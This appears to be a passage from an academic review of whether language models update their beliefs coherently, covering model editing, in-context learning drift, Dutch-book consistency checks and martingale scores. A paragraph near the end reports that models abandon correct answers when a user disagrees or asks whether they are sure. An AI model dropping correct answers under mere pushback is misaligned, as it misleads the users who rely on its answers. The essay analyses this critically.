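The experiment used an artificial world so that the right answers were known. A program generated 204 million tokens of training text from about 100,000 facts. Some properties made others more likely, as when a person's university affected the probabilities of different occupations. A language model with 83 million parameters trained on this text until it had memorized more than 90 per cent of the facts.

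The ideal Bayesian learned from the same text by counting how often each property appeared, alone and with others. It treated an edit as either 1,000 further observations or just enough to raise the new fact's probability to 0.95. The researchers made each edit to the language model with LoRA, a common method that trains a small number of added parameters.

The table shows how often the language model's answer matched the Bayesian's after edits that should have changed the most probable answer to a related question.

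| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| A related fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| The same kind of fact as the edit, about another subject | 91% | 90% |
| The related kind of fact, about another subject | 98% | 98% |

In one case, the edit changed Grace Stone Coates's university. The Bayesian's best guess about her occupation changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the language model's didn't. The language model also didn't become confident that the sentence stating her new university "is true".

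One explanation is that editing trains the model to produce a particular sentence, and nothing in its earlier training taught it to revise other predictions when a fact changes. The researchers acknowledge that a larger model might do better and that other choices of ideal Bayesian are also reasonable.

The failure doesn't necessarily expose the model to a diachronic Dutch book, because the model was compared with an outside Bayesian's posterior, not with its own earlier conditional probabilities. Suppose that before the edit the model gave probability 0.01 to the new university and, conditional on that, 0.7 to "politician". If it gives "politician" only 0.1 after the edit, it loses 0.6 × 0.01 dollars, or 0.6 cents, on a $1 ticket under Lewis's bets. If its earlier conditional probability had also been 0.1, those bets would not guarantee a loss, even if the model had learned the connection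 between universities and occupations badly.

Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, come closer to testing Lewis's condition. They trained language models on artificial texts and measured how far the models' degrees of belief violated probabilistic, logical and Bayesian constraints. According to *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, the Bayesian measures compare a model's later probabilities with its earlier ones. The models were inconsistent at first, but further training on text they had generated gradually made their beliefs more coherent.

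More recent tests measure how deeply a model has accepted a new fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) adopts three criteria from Slocum and colleagues (2025): whether the fact affects answers several inferential steps away, whether the model maintains it when directly challenged, and whether the model represents it internally like genuine knowledge. A model could meet all three criteria and still violate conditionalization, because they don't specify how much each related probability should change.

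### Continuing a list of examples

When evidence is in the input, a language model's token probabilities conditionalize on it by construction. Researchers have therefore tested further conditions that a Bayesian would satisfy if she thought the order of the examples didn't matter. For example, she would give the 21st and 25th patients on a list the same probability of infection.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) had several models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4, continue lists of simulated data. They checked whether the average prediction stayed the same from the first new item to later ones. They compared the results with those of a Bayesian program that had generated continuations in the same way, since even a perfect learner's results would vary by chance.

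One task gave the models 50 zeros and ones, each drawn with the same probability of being a one. When the models added 25 more digits, most of their results fell within the Bayesian program's range, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they added 100, more of the results fell outside it. On a list of numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed when the data were descriptions of patients' symptoms and diseases.

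The failures on long lists may be partly due to small errors accumulating. A model with a 1 per cent chance of losing track of the task at each new digit would have a 22 per cent chance of doing so within 25 digits and a 63 per cent chance within 100. Falck and colleagues mostly used short continuations for this reason.

These failures don't expose the model to a diachronic Dutch book in bets on the tokens. A model whose predictions drift upward has a joint distribution in which later patients are more likely to be infected. Someone could coherently hold that view during a growing epidemic. A bookmaker can guarantee a profit only if the model also sells tickets on the 25th patient at its price for tickets on the 21st.

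*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) measures the same kind of drift on multiple-choice questions, where researchers can read the model's probability for every answer directly. The drift was greatest near the start of a series of generated answers. Further training that penalized a model for inconsistency reduced the drift sharply, so it isn't inevitable in language models.

Models also often change their predictions when the same examples appear in a different order. Awada (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, traces this order effect to how the network encodes each token's position, and argues that models can still predict almost as well as a Bayesian. Like a regret bound, this claim is about accuracy, and it doesn't make the models' predictions coherent.

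### Learning what a user prefers

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, studied a task in which a language model has to infer a user's preferences. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user prefers. An ideal Bayesian assistant works out from these choices how much the user cares about price, duration, number of stops and departure time.

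Researchers trained one version of the language model Gemma-2 9B on the assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes, and another on the users' actual choices. On new problems, the first version agreed with the assistant 84 per cent of the time and the second 69 per cent, while the original model did little better than chance. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either trained version.

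Simple linear decoders also estimated the assistant's beliefs from the networks' internal activity, and did so more accurately for the version that had trained on the assistant's recommendations. But this again compares the networks with an outside Bayesian. A model that started with different expectations about users could disagree with the assistant on many flights and still conditionalize perfectly.

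*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) proposes a test that uses the model's own probabilities. The researchers measure the probability the model assigns to a piece of text under each of two hypotheses. The ratio of these probabilities determines how much the text should change the model's log odds between the hypotheses. The researchers then add the text to the input, measure the actual change, and calculate the correlation between expected and actual changes over many examples.

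If the model's outputs are all prices, a mismatch here exposes it to Lewis's bets. But a perfect correlation doesn't rule out a loss. Suppose the doctor's log odds always moved half as far as they should. Her correlation would be 1, yet a positive test would raise her probability from 0.4 to only 0.5 instead of 0.6, and she would lose 5 cents on a $1 ticket.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the same measure to games, but takes the probabilities of an opponent's moves from the opponent's own model. A player that assigns different probabilities to those moves could therefore get a low score even if it conditionalizes correctly using its own probabilities.

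### Arbitrage between answers

Other researchers collect a model's answers to related questions and look for a set of bets that guarantees a profit. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) did this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using ten kinds of check on questions about future events. They counted a failure if the answers were at least as inconsistent as assigning probabilities of 0.5 to a proposition and 0.6 to its negation. The table shows some failure rates for OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models.

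| What the answers should satisfy | Prediction-market questions | Questions based on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
| The same answer to two wordings of a question | 56% | 53% |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |
| P(A) = the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by P(B) and P(not B) | 47% | 45% |

The last check resembles the martingale condition, but the model answers all the questions without learning whether B is true, so a failure only allows a Dutch book at a single time. Each answer came from a separate query, so random variation between queries may account for some failures.

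Models that did better on the check in the third row also tended to make more accurate forecasts. The correlation was 0.92 for prediction-market questions and 0.71 for news questions, though this may be partly because stronger models are better at both. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to remove the arbitrage on particular checks, neither its results on the other checks nor the accuracy of its forecasts reliably improved. A forecaster that always answered "50 per cent" would pass the first, second and fourth checks in the table.

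Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against language models' forecasts of stock returns, and still found substantial incoherence. Adding irrelevant details to a question could increase the incoherence about tenfold. *From Prompts to Posteriors* likewise looks for one-time Dutch books, for example by asking about the same event under different descriptions.

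### Probabilities that change as a model reasons

A model may also change its stated opinion while it works through a problem. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online forum, and decisions about whether to accept research papers. A separate model assigned a probability to the opinion expressed at each stage of the reasoning.

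The score is the slope of a line that predicts the change in probability from the starting probability. With a score of 0.1, a probability that starts at 0.8 moves upward by 0.05 more, on average, than one that starts at 0.3. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. Instructions to think critically hardly changed the overall average.

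He and colleagues interpret a positive score as "belief entrenchment", a tendency to move further toward whatever one already thinks. In forecasting, predictions were less accurate when scores were further from zero. Independent errors in measuring the starting opinions would tend to lower the score, so they can't explain the positive results.

But the score averages over the questions the researchers chose, while the martingale condition averages over possible outcomes, weighted by the model's own probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives credence 0.6 to events that happen 80 per cent of the time and 0.4 to events that happen 20 per cent of the time. When she learns the outcomes and conditionalizes, her credences rise on average in the first group and fall in the second. Her score is positive, but no bookmaker with the same information can guarantee her a loss.

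People also sometimes treat a change of answer as a sign of irrational updating. Earlier experiments found that language models may abandon a correct answer when a user disagrees or merely asks whether they are sure. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) argues that these experiments don't establish what else the model believes, what it takes the challenge as evidence for, or whether its answers express its beliefs.

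Suppose a model is 80 per cent confident in an answer, and expects users to challenge 20 per cent of its correct answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. Its probability of a challenge is 0.28, and its confidence in the answer given a challenge is 0.16 / 0.28, or about 0.57, so conditionalization requires a large drop in confidence when a user objects. If the model drops to 0.3 instead, and a bookmaker could have predicted this, Lewis's bets cost it about 7.6 cents on a $1 ticket. To find out whether a real model is vulnerable to such bets, researchers would have to ask it, before challenging its answer, how likely a challenge is if the answer is correct and if it is wrong.
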